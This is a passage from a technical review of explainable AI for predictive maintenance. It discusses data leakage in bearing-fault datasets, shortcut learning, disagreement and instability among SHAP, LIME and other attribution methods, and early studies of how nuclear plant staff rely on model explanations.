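| Paderborn | 61% | 92% | 100% |
| Ottawa | 90% | 94% | 100% |

The CWRU gap is probably larger than the effect of leakage alone. The unseen bearings in that experiment also had faults of a different size, and each network had trained on only three recordings, one per fault type.

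The Ottawa gap is smaller for two reasons. The Ottawa researchers recorded every bearing when healthy and then at two stages of damage, so recognising the bearing doesn't reveal whether it is faulty. In the leaky test, only the severe-fault signals came from bearings used in training.

The poor results on Paderborn are the most worrying for maintenance, because Vieira and colleagues used only bearings whose damage had developed through wear. The original Paderborn study reported 98.3% accuracy with what appears to be a strict division by bearing, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

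Leakage can also lead a plant to choose the wrong model. Vieira and colleagues simulated bearings with three noisy features that indicate a fault, plus one feature that merely identifies each bearing. The three fault features differ by 1.5 between healthy and faulty bearings, with noise of standard deviation 1. No classifier that uses only these features can be right more often than

Φ(1.5 × √3 / 2) = 90.3%

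where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On test samples from the training bearings, logistic regression beat this limit, which it could do only by recognising bearings. On new bearings, a small decision tree did better than logistic regression once the training set contained at least four bearings.

The results on the real CWRU data were similarly surprising. With a strict division, a random forest using standard vibration statistics and fault frequencies scored 85%, while the best version of the neural network scored 75%.

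Vieira and colleagues then checked 18 papers on bearing diagnosis from 2025. Eight divided their data at random, nine divided it by operating condition and one gave no details. Sixteen reported results of 98% or more. SHAP or a heat map applied to a model like theirs may accurately show the features that identify a particular bearing, which an engineer may mistake for the signature of a fault.

### Comparing many explanations

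A shortcut is hard to detect from a single explanation. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* observes that the artefacts behind shortcuts almost always appear beside valid signs of a class, so their influence on any one prediction is fairly weak. A technician who sees one odd patch in a mostly sensible heat map has little reason to worry, but would have more reason if the same patch appeared in 300 heat maps.

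*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes the standard example, an image classifier that identified horses mainly by a source tag printed on many of the horse photographs. Nobody had noticed the tag in a dataset of 9,963 images. The researchers confirmed the shortcut by adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, which the classifier then labelled a horse. Their SpRAy method groups similar heat maps so that a person can inspect a few from each group instead of thousands.

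Vieira and colleagues did a similar analysis of a network trained on the CWRU bearing data. For each fault type, they took the 15 internal features with the largest weights and plotted their values for every recording, sorted by bearing. The values were nearly identical across recordings of the same bearing at four loads, but for inner- and outer-ring faults they were inconsistent across bearings with the same kind of fault. An explanation of a single alarm could not have shown this, because a feature that is active on one bearing with an outer-ring fault can look like a general sign of outer-ring faults when no other bearing is checked.

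Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023), in *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis*, clustered local explanations for simulated turbofan engines. Their neural network predicted RUL, current health and which of five components would fail. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate Shapley values for the 129 inputs on each of 1,365 test flights, separately for each output.
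2. Compress the values into a map that keeps similar explanations close together.
3. Find the dense groups on the map.
4. Describe each group with a rule of at most two conditions on the original readings.

For RUL, the explanations fell into two groups that the flight's mean altitude separated almost perfectly. It was below about 12,150 feet in one group and above about 12,260 feet in the other.

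As with the altitude score in the earlier turbofan example, this could be a shortcut based on the type of flight. It could also be harmless, since sensors read differently at different altitudes and a good model has to allow for that. Cheng and Miao (2026) warn in *CruiseBench* that full-flight data of this kind mix signs of wear with the differences between climb, cruise and descent. Their benchmark keeps only the cruise phase, about 27% of the samples. Retraining the network on cruise data and clustering again could show whether the altitude groups matter.

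The health predictions are harder to assess because the pattern looks reasonable. One rule described a mostly healthy group as an engine's first 16 flights, and another described the unhealthy group as flights from the 33rd onwards. Cohen and colleagues call this intuitive, since engines start out healthy. But a model that predicted health from age alone would produce the same groups. It would label an engine damaged on its tenth flight as healthy and a well-preserved engine on its fortieth as unhealthy.

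Here the clustering did reveal what the model relies on, and the answer was easy to accept because it was physically plausible. The test results don't settle the matter either, since the researchers divided the flights at random and flights by the same engine could fall in both the training and the test set.

Clustering can also leave out the cases that matter most. Each group needed at least 40 flights, and the rules could use only the ten inputs with the highest average importance, so a rare shortcut could be missing from both the groups and the rules. For component failures, the clusters included only flights for which the network predicted a failure, so they left out the quarter of low-pressure compressor failures that it missed. It would be more useful to a safety engineer to cluster every flight and then check which "healthy" groups contain real failures.

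### New sensors and changed conditions

A model that was sound when it entered service can go wrong later. Pashami and colleagues note that the statistical properties of industrial data shift with the seasons and economic trends. Replacing a sensor can change them suddenly.

Suppose staff fit new vibration sensors to 200 of the pumps that show no signs of trouble, and the new sensors wrongly read high. Each of those pumps now scores 12% instead of 2%. That is below the alarm level, so nobody sees an explanation. Across the fleet, however, the mean absolute SHAP value for vibration rises from 0.25 to

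(10 × 25 + 200 × 10) / 1,000 = 2.25

A weekly chart would show a ninefold jump.

Now suppose the faulty sensors are on the ten dangerous pumps and read low. The pumps' scores fall from 42% to 2% and the alarms stop, so the alarm list looks the same as it would after a successful repair. The fleet-wide value for vibration falls to zero, which would also happen after a real repair, but a planner who knew that nobody had repaired those pumps would have reason to question the drop.

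A simple count of readings would also catch the first problem, since the share of pumps with high vibration jumps from 1% to 21%. The SHAP chart also indicates how much the change affects the predictions, because a shift in an input that the model ignores wouldn't appear on it. The chart needs the same baseline every week, or the values could change just because the baseline did.

Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik (2026), in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, show how badly a change in recording equipment can affect a model. They use macro-F1, which combines missed faults and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages those scores. A perfect score is 1. On CWRU data, the best networks scored 1.000 at a new load, 0.512 on unseen faults and 0.363 when the sampling rate changed from 12,000 to 48,000 readings per second. Random guessing among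 three equally common classes would score about 0.333.

The researchers fed the network windows of 2,048 readings without resampling them, which probably explains part of the last drop. Each window covered 43 milliseconds instead of 171, so a vibration at 3,000 Hz appeared where the network had learned to expect one at 750 Hz. Resampling would correct this, but only if someone knew that the sampling rate had changed. Knap and colleagues leave the slower problems of ageing sensors and long-term drift to future work.

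Some systems update themselves to keep up with such changes, which creates a different risk. In the Porto metro system, readings that the autoencoder classes as normal go back into its training data, and the alarm threshold moves with them. If a fault develops slowly enough to stay under the threshold, the system could gradually come to treat it as normal. The program that learns the rules also updates continuously, so comparing its current full rule set with one saved after the last overhaul might reveal the shift. Explanations of alarms couldn't reveal it, because there would be no alarms to explain.

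### Could careful testing replace the explanations?

Careful testing catches many of these errors. Vieira and colleagues exposed the leakage in bearing studies by choosing different test recordings, without using attributions. They recommend keeping all data from one bearing in either the training set or the test set, never both. A plant with no record of which bearing was which can split its data by sensor, by group of neighbouring sensors or by whole machine.

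*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests another easy test, which is to train a model without access to the intended features and see whether it does surprisingly well. For the turbofans, the model could be given only the flight number. If it judged engine health as well as the full network did, the network's accuracy would not show that it detects wear. This test works even when the shortcut looks physically sensible, because nobody has to judge whether the shortcut is plausible.

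However, testing can separate a shortcut from a real sign of a fault only if the data include cases where one appears without the other. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that cases without the shortcut are often under-represented, which causes problems in both training and evaluation. No pump in the fleet has debris without vibration, so no way of dividing the fleet could test that case. Vieira and colleagues add that if every faulty recording in a dataset contained some interference that the healthy ones lacked, even a strict division by bearing would not expose the shortcut. An effect plot or a set of attributions might still reveal it.

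*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) finds that anomaly detectors are often right for the wrong reasons, in ways that standard validation doesn't detect. It attributes the problem mainly to the detectors' structure, which prevents them from using the relevant features however much data they receive. The paper suggests combining detectors of different types so that their weaknesses cancel out.

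Explanations are also useful after a test has failed. Engineers can tell from a score of 61% on new Paderborn bearings that the network doesn't generalise, but not what to change. The plot of internal features for CWRU suggested that the network had memorised bearings, so training on more bearings might help. Vieira and colleagues found that it helped on every dataset, and on the Ottawa data it helped even when they kept the total amount of training constant. Explanations can also suggest new tests. Few engineers would think of withholding engines by flight altitude before seeing the turbofan clusters.

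Some diagnoses require both an explanation and validation results. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) tracks how a model's use of each input develops during training. When the researchers planted a noisy copy of the correct answer among the inputs, it dominated the model almost immediately and stayed dominant. According to the paper, this pattern indicates a leak if the validation results are perfect and a spurious correlation if they are poor. The experiment was also easier than most real cases, because the planted answer had its own column. A bearing's identity is spread through thousands of vibration readings, so no single input would stand out.

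## Are explanations of single predictions reliable enough to act on?

Explanations of single predictions are reliable enough for suggesting what a technician should inspect first, but not for deciding which part to replace. In tests on simulated engines and real hard disks, the highest-scoring inputs often depended on the explanation method and its settings. Training the same kind of model a second time also changed the scores.

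Suppose a model predicts that an engine has little life left, and the exhaust temperature gets the highest score. That explanation could be right or wrong in three separate ways:

- It matches the model if the prediction really depends on that temperature. Researchers call this fidelity or faithfulness.
- It matches the physics if exhaust temperature really changes in this way as such an engine wears.
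- It identifies the cause if it leads to the part that is making the temperature rise, which could be a compressor some distance from the sensor.

Most published tests check only the match with the model.

### Different methods select different sensors

*Explainable Predictive Maintenance is Not Enough* (Kundu and Hoque, 2023) applies SHAP and LIME to a neural network's prediction of remaining useful life for one simulated engine in the C-MAPSS dataset. SHAP ranked sensors 9, 14 and 11 highest, while LIME ranked 12, 4 and 9 highest. Researchers call such conflicts between explanation methods the disagreement problem.

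Ndao, Youness and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Explainability in Predictive Maintenance*, found the same problem in the hardest part of C-MAPSS, which has six operating conditions and two kinds of fault. They explained one prediction for Engine 20 with LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model) and L2X (which trains a selector to pick the most informative inputs).

| Method | Most important readings for Engine 20 |
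|---|---|
| LIME | Low-pressure turbine outlet temperature, high-pressure compressor outlet pressure, high-pressure turbine coolant flow, low-pressure compressor outlet temperature |
| KernelSHAP | Bypass ratio, bleed enthalpy, coolant flow to both turbines |
| L2X | High-pressure compressor outlet temperature, low-pressure turbine outlet temperature, corrected core speed |

No reading appears in all three lists.

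An earlier study, *Performance of Explainable AI Methods in Asset Failure Prediction* (Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, 2022), compared more models. The researchers trained five on data from 100 simulated engines, each of which developed one of two faults. The models were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 14.8 to 15.4 cycles. The researchers used SHAP and LIME to explain four of the models' predictions for ten randomly chosen engines. The fifth model, an Explainable Boosting Machine, needs no separate explanation method because it adds up a readable contribution from each input.

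They measured how similar two explanations were with

consistency = 1 / (1 + distance between the two sets of scores)

which equals 1 for identical explanations. Two tree-based models explained by the same method were more alike than one model explained by both SHAP and LIME. The choice of method therefore affected the scores at least as much as some changes of model did. When the researchers plotted the explanations of one neural network, the SHAP scores separated along two paths, as the sensor readings did for the two faults. The LIME scores formed four regions that nothing in the data explained.

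*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many such disagreements are only apparent. Two methods can contradict each other only if they try to calculate the same quantity, with the same baseline and the same way of altering inputs. SHAP and LIME, as people usually run them, don't meet this condition. For the invented pump with high vibration and debris, SHAP gives vibration 25 points and a narrow LIME fit gives it 40, and both are correct.

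The paper proposes checking four things in order:

1. Do both methods explain the same output and group the inputs in the same way?
2. Do they use the same baseline and treat missing inputs alike?
3. How far is each result from one calculated with many more samples?
4. If everything matches so far, do the scores still differ?

Only a difference that remains at the last step is a real disagreement. This procedure would help a developer understand the lists for Engine 20, but a technician would still have three lists and no way to choose between them.

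### Explaining the same input twice

A basic test of an explanation method is whether it produces the same scores when it explains the same input twice, a property researchers call identity. Published results on this test vary greatly.

| Study and setting | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Amato, Ferraro and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Assessment of eXplainable AI Tools*, hard disks | 100% | 0% |
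| Kundu and Hoque, neural network, simplest C-MAPSS engines | 80% | 8% |
| Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, altered readings set to zero | 100% | 100% |
| The same study, altered readings replaced with normally distributed noise | 0% | 0.8% |

The definitions aren't exactly the same, but settings clearly matter as much as the choice between SHAP and LIME. Amato and colleagues attribute LIME's result to random sampling, since LIME draws new altered copies every time it runs and its fitted slopes change as a result. But Solís-Martín and colleagues also got scores near zero when they replaced readings with their local average, which involves no random values. Random filling therefore can't be the whole explanation.

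Software can pass this test by using the same random seed each time, but this repeats the same sampling error, which only a larger sample reduces.

The hard-disk study compared SHAP and LIME explanations of a recurrent network that sorted disks into four levels of health. It concludes that SHAP is better overall, although the results were mixed. SHAP scored higher on identity (identical inputs get identical explanations). LIME scored higher on stability (similar inputs get similar explanations), with 95.5% of cases passing against 85.5% for SHAP. Both scored 100% on separability (different inputs get different explanations).

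### Does the explanation match the model?

Some researchers use the additivity of SHAP scores as a test of fidelity. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) does so for energy systems, where the test can catch approximation errors. However, many wrong ways of dividing the points among the inputs also give the right total. Giving the pump's vibration 0 points and its debris 40 would pass just as well as giving them 25 and 15. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which isn't about maintenance, the sums were correct to about 16 decimal places in all 3,240 SHAP explanations. The paper notes that the sums are correct by construction and carry no information about stability.

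LIME has no such guarantee. In the same paper, LIME's simple model typically reproduced only about 55% of the variation in the complex model's outputs near the input (a median R² of 0.545), and for a fifth of the explanations it reproduced less than 50%. A display of LIME scores should therefore include the R² of that explanation.

A deletion test is more demanding. It removes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how far the prediction moves. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on C-MAPSS for three explanation methods. These were Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the attention weights of a transformer. Occlusion blanks out small patches of the input and records how the prediction changes. Attention weights show how much weight the network gives to each cycle.

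The researchers ranked every combination of sensor and cycle, then set the top 20% to zero, which in their scaled data is each sensor's average. They also started from a blank window and restored only the top 20%. The table gives the results for 40 test engines with one operating condition and one kind of fault. The last two columns are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

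| Method | Change in predicted RUL after deletion (cycles) | Remaining difference after restoration (cycles) | Agreement after adding noise | Agreement after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 | 11.7 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 | 10.7 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 12.6 | 39.1 | 0.98 | Not tested |

Integrated Gradients and occlusion found inputs that matter a lot to the model. Deleting those inputs moved the prediction by 35 to 61 cycles even in data with six operating conditions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend either method and say nobody should use attention weights to pick out a sensor. The attention scores in their model apply to a whole cycle, so they can't distinguish one sensor from another.

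The comparison isn't entirely fair to attention, because the researchers tested it on a transformer and the other two methods on a recurrent network. Occlusion also has an advantage, because it calculates its scores by setting readings to zero, as the test does.

The study doesn't report what happens after deleting 20% of the inputs at random, so part of the 35-cycle change could come from losing that much data. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) includes this control. Across six models that predict how goods will travel, removing SHAP's top five inputs changed the predicted probabilities by 19.3 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for LIME's top five and 5.9 for five chosen at random. Both methods clearly beat random removal, but the test gives little reason to prefer either when they disagree.

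### Noise, retraining and correlated sensors

In the turbofan test, the explanations from all three methods hardly changed when the researchers added noise equal to 5% of each sensor's usual spread. This included the attention scores, which did badly in the deletion test, so an explanation can be stable without showing which inputs the model relies on.

An explanation can also be accurate but unstable. In the five-model comparison, the Explainable Boosting Machine's explanations were less stable than SHAP's. But the model adds up exactly these contributions to make its prediction, so the fluctuations are in the model itself. A smoother explanation would have scored better on stability but described the model less accurately.

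*LiteInception* (2026), a study of faults in light aircraft, tests whether larger amounts of noise change an explanation, as they should. The researchers expect the scores to spread out once noise has destroyed the features that the model relies on. Scores that stayed concentrated on the same sensors would be a bad sign.

Retraining the network changed the rankings much more than small amounts of noise did. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second recurrent network of the same design on the same data, starting from different random numbers. The rankings from the two networks had a correlation of only 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review, lists sensitivity to both noise and model initialisation among the weaknesses of heat-map methods. These results confirm the concern about initialisation but not the one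 about noise, at least at the noise level tested. The correlations come from a single pair of networks and could easily differ for another pair.

Correlated sensors are a likely reason. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships* (2026) notes that the measurements in C-MAPSS are physically related. As a compressor wears, several temperatures, pressures and speeds change together, so a model can get much the same information from any of them.

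Suppose an engine has two thermometers, A and B, that always agree. One model adds 10 points to its fault score when A is high and ignores B. Another adds 10 points when B is high and ignores A. The models make identical predictions, but accurate explanations would attribute them to different thermometers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that agree in their predictions and finds that their SHAP scores can still differ, depending on the type of model.

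Two versions of SHAP can give different but defensible explanations of the same model's prediction. One changes A while holding B fixed, and gives A 10 points and B none, which matches the formula. The other credits each reading for how much information it provides about the prediction. Since B is as informative as A, each thermometer gets 5 points. Herbinger and colleagues show that correlation alone can cause such a difference, even for an input with a straight-line effect and no interactions.

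A practical remedy is to score correlated sensors as a group. The two thermometers together get 10 points under either model and either version of SHAP. The group score is enough for the technician, because both thermometers point to the same part of the engine. Whoever maintains the instruments still needs the separate scores, since a fault in thermometer A would affect only one of the models.

### Altered inputs and overlapping windows

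Correlated sensors are also a problem for methods that alter the inputs. Like partial dependence, these methods can create combinations of readings that no real machine would produce, such as a failing compressor's pressures with a healthy one's temperature. Deletion tests can do the same, so a good result may partly reflect the model's strong reaction to unrealistic inputs. The freight study reduced this risk because each input it altered was a yes-or-no indicator that stayed at 0 or 1.

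Solís-Martín and colleagues found that an explanation's stability can depend heavily on the values used to replace parts of the input. They explained a convolutional network that predicts RUL for simulated engines, using 256 windows, each with 20 signals and 160 time steps. To measure stability, they checked whether more similar windows also had more similar explanations. LIME's correlation was 0.55 when altered segments were set to zero, but 0.13 when they were replaced with normally distributed noise. SHAP's correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.04. Readers of a paper that uses SHAP therefore need to know which replacement values it used.

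Overlapping windows can make correct explanations look contradictory. For example, a model might receive readings from three cycles and subtract the earliest from the latest. If a sensor jumps by 5 units at cycle 150 and then returns to normal, that reading contributes +5 to the prediction made at cycle 150, nothing to the one at cycle 151, and −5 to the one at cycle 152. A chart that plots scores against the date of the reading would show the same event counting first for an alarm and then against it. Plotting the window beside the scores would show why.

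Overlap also affects the tests themselves, because 256 windows can contain much less evidence than 256 separate engines would.

### Scores for explanations disagree too

Researchers have devised many measures of explanation quality, partly to settle disagreements between methods. Ndao and colleagues checked whether six of these measures agree. They trained a recurrent network with 120 combinations of smoothing, window length and maximum RUL. They then explained the predictions with the three methods used for Engine 20 and studied how the measures varied together.

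Three of the six measures use both p, the prediction error with all inputs, and e, the error after removing the inputs that the explanation ranks as unimportant.

- Coherence is |p − e|, and lower is better.
- Congruence is the standard deviation of coherence over many cases, and lower is better.
- Completeness is e / p, and a value near 1 is best.

The researchers found that coherence and congruence rose together while completeness fell. These results mostly agree, because low coherence and high completeness are both good, although the researchers present them as part of a puzzling pattern. The real conflicts involve stability, which sometimes moved in the opposite direction to completeness, and selectivity, which measures the damage done by removing the top-ranked inputs and had no consistent relation to the rest. With the best settings, all three methods scored a perfect 1.00 for stability,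 even though they selected different sensors for Engine 20.

Researchers disagree about whether higher or lower scores are better on some measures of explanation quality. Solís-Martín and colleagues compared five methods in 13 configurations on eight measures, and concluded that Grad-CAM was the most effective because it had the highest value on five of them. If lower is better on two of those five, coherence and congruence, as Ndao and colleagues say, Grad-CAM came last on both. On two others, identity and separability, it tied with many other configurations. On the fifth, stability, its 0.65 was the best result outright. The two groups also give the same formula for a measure called acumen, but disagree about whether an important input should become unimportant or stay important after someone alters it.

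Combining the measures doesn't solve the problem. Kundu and Hoque merged four of them into a "trust score" and used it to choose among SHAP, LIME and Anchor, which explains a prediction with if-then rules. They calculated the score for batches of ten predictions from their neural network. SHAP scored highest most often, but LIME won some batches, including one where SHAP had the better average on three of the four measures. A score like this always ranks one method first, even when all the explanations are wrong. Technicians could also end up checking different sensors from one batch to the next just because the software had switched methods.

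### Does the explanation match the physics?

In *Relation between prognostics predictor evaluation metrics and local interpretability SHAP values*, Baptista, Goebel and Henriques (2022) looked for a connection between SHAP scores and physical wear. Engineers consider a sensor useful for prognosis if its readings are monotonic (moving in one direction as the machine ages), trendable (following a similar curve in every machine) and prognosable (reaching a similar value at the end of each machine's life).

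The researchers calculated SHAP values for 14 sensors over the lives of simulated engines, using a linear regression and two neural networks. For each property, they ranked the sensors twice, once from the readings and once from the SHAP values. The correlations between the two rankings were highest for linear regression (0.83 to 0.98) and lowest for a simple neural network (0.52 to 0.58). The researchers conclude that "we can trust SHAP values".

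That conclusion goes too far. In a linear model, if the method treats the inputs as independent, the SHAP value of input i is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where wᵢ is the input's weight. If a reading rises steadily, its SHAP value must rise or fall steadily too. This would be true of an hour meter, which rises perfectly steadily and measures no wear at all. The result is still useful for finding problems. If a sensor changes smoothly while its SHAP value jumps about, a developer should find out why.

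Stronger tests need a known right answer. When researchers simulate a fault, they know which frequencies contain it because they chose them. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* points out that with recordings from real bearings, researchers first have to work out the characteristics of each fault. *SHEP* found attribution harder for healthy bearings and ball faults, which had no clear repeating pattern in the data. The fault-frequency check described earlier works best for inner- and outer-ring faults, so a plant can't assume that an explanation method that passes the check on those faults is equally good for others.

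### Does the explanation identify the cause?

An explanation can match the model perfectly and still attribute the prediction entirely to something unrelated to the fault. Haufe and colleagues prove this with simple models, and predicting bearing faults provides a clear example.

Suppose a healthy bearing always runs 40 °C hotter than the surrounding air. A sensible model of excess heat is

score = bearing temperature − air temperature − 40

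| | Air | Bearing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy bearing on a mild day (baseline) | 15 °C | 55 °C | 0 |
| Faulty bearing on a cold day | 5 °C | 55 °C | 10 |

The bearing temperature is the same in both rows, so SHAP assigns it 0 points and the air temperature all 10. The air is unrelated to the fault, but the higher score is correct because 55 °C is too hot for a bearing on such a cold day.

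Statisticians call an input like air temperature a suppressor variable. It improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input, although it has no statistical relation to the fault. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that assign importance to suppressors. A deletion test wouldn't detect this error, because changing the air temperature changes the model's output.

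They argue that the field needs formal definitions of what an explanation should establish. They propose, for example, that a method must assign importance to an input only if that input is statistically associated with the outcome the model is trained to predict. Researchers could then test methods on artificial data where they know which inputs have this association. This would improve on measures that check only whether scores are smooth or add up.

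The SHAP score correctly describes the model, which does use air temperature, but a technician wants to know about the bearing. Engineers can easily fix this here by giving the model the difference between the two temperatures as a single input. The credit then goes to "bearing temperature above air temperature". They can do this only for relationships they already know about.

Even an input that is associated with the fault may not be its cause, since many readings, like oil debris, are only symptoms. Explanations of RUL models are also limited because, according to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, the models' internal features typically represent remaining life and not the state of any particular component. If fan wear and compressor wear shorten an engine's life equally, such a model is unlikely to learn to distinguish them, and if it doesn't, explaining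 its prediction can't show which one is present.

Fault classifiers learn to separate faults, but their explanations for different faults can overlap. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) applied Integrated Gradients to vibration recordings. The method gave high scores to parts of the signal that the study describes as showing shared fault characteristics, including high frequencies between 100 and 300 milliseconds. A spring under too much tension shortens the vibration, while a worn damper makes it stronger, so an engineer has to look at the signal in the highlighted region to tell which has happened.

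### Inspecting before replacing

An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if staff test the suspected part before replacing it. In the earlier workshop example, which had three possible parts, staff replaced the suggested part without checking it. If they had a reliable test for each part, a wrong suggestion would lead to one or two extra tests, and no train would leave with the fault.

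The test must be independent of the model and its inputs. If a temperature sensor has drifted, reading it again will only repeat the error. A pressure test on the valve or a separate vibration measurement on the bearing could reveal the error. If the test finds nothing, the alarm should stay open while staff check the other parts.

An explanation can safely change the order of inspections or add one, but it shouldn't remove a safety inspection. In the bearing example, the explanation gave the faulty bearing's own temperature a score of zero, and a technician who skipped the bearing for that reason would miss the fault. Imperfect explanations are also harder to defend when the inspection itself is expensive or dangerous, such as opening an engine.

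Nguyen and colleagues recommend that any report an engineer will read beside a work order include the model's accuracy on standard test engines, a deletion curve, and the agreement between explanations after retraining. If deleting the 20% of inputs ranked most important barely changes the prediction, they write, the heatmap should not be treated as a diagnosis. These checks would show when an explanation doesn't match the model, but they can't replace the physical test, because the bearing model would pass all three.

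### Does averaging remove the errors?

Averaging many local explanations into a global one removes some random errors but keeps the systematic ones. Even the random errors don't always disappear, because the usual global measure drops the minus signs before averaging. Suppose a sensor has no effect on the model, but sampling adds an error to each of its scores, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 cycles. Its mean absolute score will settle at

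5 × √(2/π) ≈ 4.0 cycles

however many engines the fleet contains. To avoid this, a developer can explain each prediction many times and average the results with their signs, then drop the signs and average over the fleet.

Repeating the calculation does not remove suppressor variables from the average. In a hypothetical fleet of healthy bearings, half are in air at 5 °C and half at 25 °C. With the same baseline as before, air temperature contributes +10 points at 5 °C and −10 at 25 °C, and bearing temperature contributes the opposite amount. Both inputs have a global importance of 10, although every bearing scores zero. Haufe and colleagues find the same flaw in two other global methods, partial dependence and permutation importance, the latter of which shuffles an input's values and measures the loss of accuracy.

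Explanation methods can also still disagree after their scores are averaged across predictions. In the hard-disk study, SHAP's global ranking put hours of use first and temperature second among nine inputs. When Amato and colleagues averaged LIME's scores, hours of use came last and temperature seventh. The two averages may treat negative scores differently, which could explain part of the gap.

Averaged explanations can also leave out the cases that need the most attention. *LiteInception* averages its explanations over 30 examples of each fault "to eliminate individual variation", and uses only examples that the model diagnosed correctly. This gives a reasonable picture of a typical, correctly diagnosed fault, but doesn't show why the model misdiagnosed an unusual one.

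Averaging over retrained models can hide which inputs each model uses. The freight study concludes that the disagreements it observed between models reflect real differences in the inputs they use. With the two thermometers, an average over both models would give A and B 5 points each, although each model uses only one of them. A developer deciding which sensors the engine needs could use that average, but an engineer investigating an alarm needs the scores for the model that raised it.

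## Do explanations help maintenance staff decide better?

There is very little evidence on whether explanations help maintenance staff make better decisions. Nuclear plant workers have told researchers that they find explanations useful, but those studies didn't measure whether explanations helped them judge faults more accurately. The clearest measured benefit is among factory workers who check new products for defects, which is a different job from maintenance.

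### What nuclear plant staff said

Idaho National Laboratory has developed VIPER, a maintenance tool for the pumps that circulate cooling water at two nuclear plant sites in the United States. Its models diagnose waterbox fouling, a build-up of debris where the cooling water enters the condenser. The screen shows the diagnosis, the model's confidence, trends in the readings and a LIME or SHAP ranking of the inputs.

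For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) showed a reduced version of the tool at a nuclear instrumentation conference and collected 32 questionnaires. Twenty-eight respondents agreed that the ranking made them more comfortable with the model's recommendation. Only seven said they would trust the model over their own conclusion if the two conflicted, while nine said they wouldn't and 16 were neutral. The second result matters more for maintenance, because advice changes a decision only when the person would otherwise have decided differently. The respondents probably didn't include the operators the laboratory designed the tool for.

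A later study tested people closer to those users. In *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance*, Walker, Lin and colleagues (2024) recruited seven people with some exposure to nuclear maintenance and a combined 50 years of maintenance experience. Each viewed the tool remotely for 30 to 60 minutes while a researcher operated it. Six correctly identified the model's current diagnosis. Most said they relied on the feature-importance table to verify it, although some didn't understand how the table related to the check boxes on the same screen. Several found the graphs of past readings very helpful, and three wanted more context, such as a comparison of healthy and fouled conditions.

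These answers show that people used the table, but not that it helped them catch a wrong diagnosis. The study had no comparison group without the table and no test of whether participants could tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. A model that misdiagnoses a pump still has a most important input, so the table can only direct the user to a reading worth checking and can't verify the diagnosis by itself.

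The same researchers demonstrated the tool for two to five minutes at a utility's staff event. Of 22 people asked what was unnecessary on the screen, 17 said nothing was, and the researchers took this as a sign that users want as much information as possible. But people can want more information than they use well. Three remarks hinted at a fear of being replaced by AI, which a clearer chart is unlikely to ease.

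### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Trust is an attitude that people report in questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour that researchers can observe. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI systems. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, such as replacing a healthy valve because of a false alarm or leaving a failing pump in service because the model gave it a low fault score. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, such as dismissing a correct alarm.

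Pashami and colleagues worry about under-reliance, arguing that predictive maintenance can't deliver the expected savings if technicians distrust the system and second-guess its predictions. But second-guessing is the right response to a wrong prediction, so how often staff agree with the model is a poor measure of how well they use it.

Two technicians who each act on 80 of 100 alarms both agree with the model 80% of the time, but they may not decide equally well. If 80 of the alarms are correct, a technician who acts on all of those and dismisses the 20 false ones makes the right decision in every case. A technician who acts on 60 correct alarms and all 20 false ones dismisses 20 real faults and makes the right decision in only 60 cases.

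To separate such people, most of the experiments in the review asked participants to make a judgement on their own, then showed them the advice and let them change their minds. The informative cases are those in which the participant's first judgement differed from the model's advice.

| First judgement | Model | Person keeps the first judgement | Person switches to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
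| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the model |

Researchers can then calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of bottom-row cases in which people switch, and relative self-reliance is the share of top-row cases in which they don't. Someone who always follows the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

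Walker and colleagues propose a similar procedure for nuclear staff, in which users enter a diagnosis before the tool reveals the model's. They expect trust to grow as the two diagnoses match more often. But the user and the model can both miss the same fault, so the experiment would need inspection results to show whether the trust was justified.

Training people to look for errors in a model's advice doesn't necessarily help them judge that advice. For lack of a maintenance experiment on this, the example is *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), in which 234 people tried to detect fake hotel reviews with the help of a model and words highlighted by LIME. Some participants first practised on eight reviews and corrected the highlights, and the model was wrong about half of these reviews. The practice was meant to teach them when to rely on the model, but they relied on it less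 without getting better at choosing when to do so. The paper suggests that seeing the model's weaknesses early may have made people underestimate it. A plant that introduced a new model by showing staff its worst mistakes might get the same result.

### Measured decisions in a factory and in radiology

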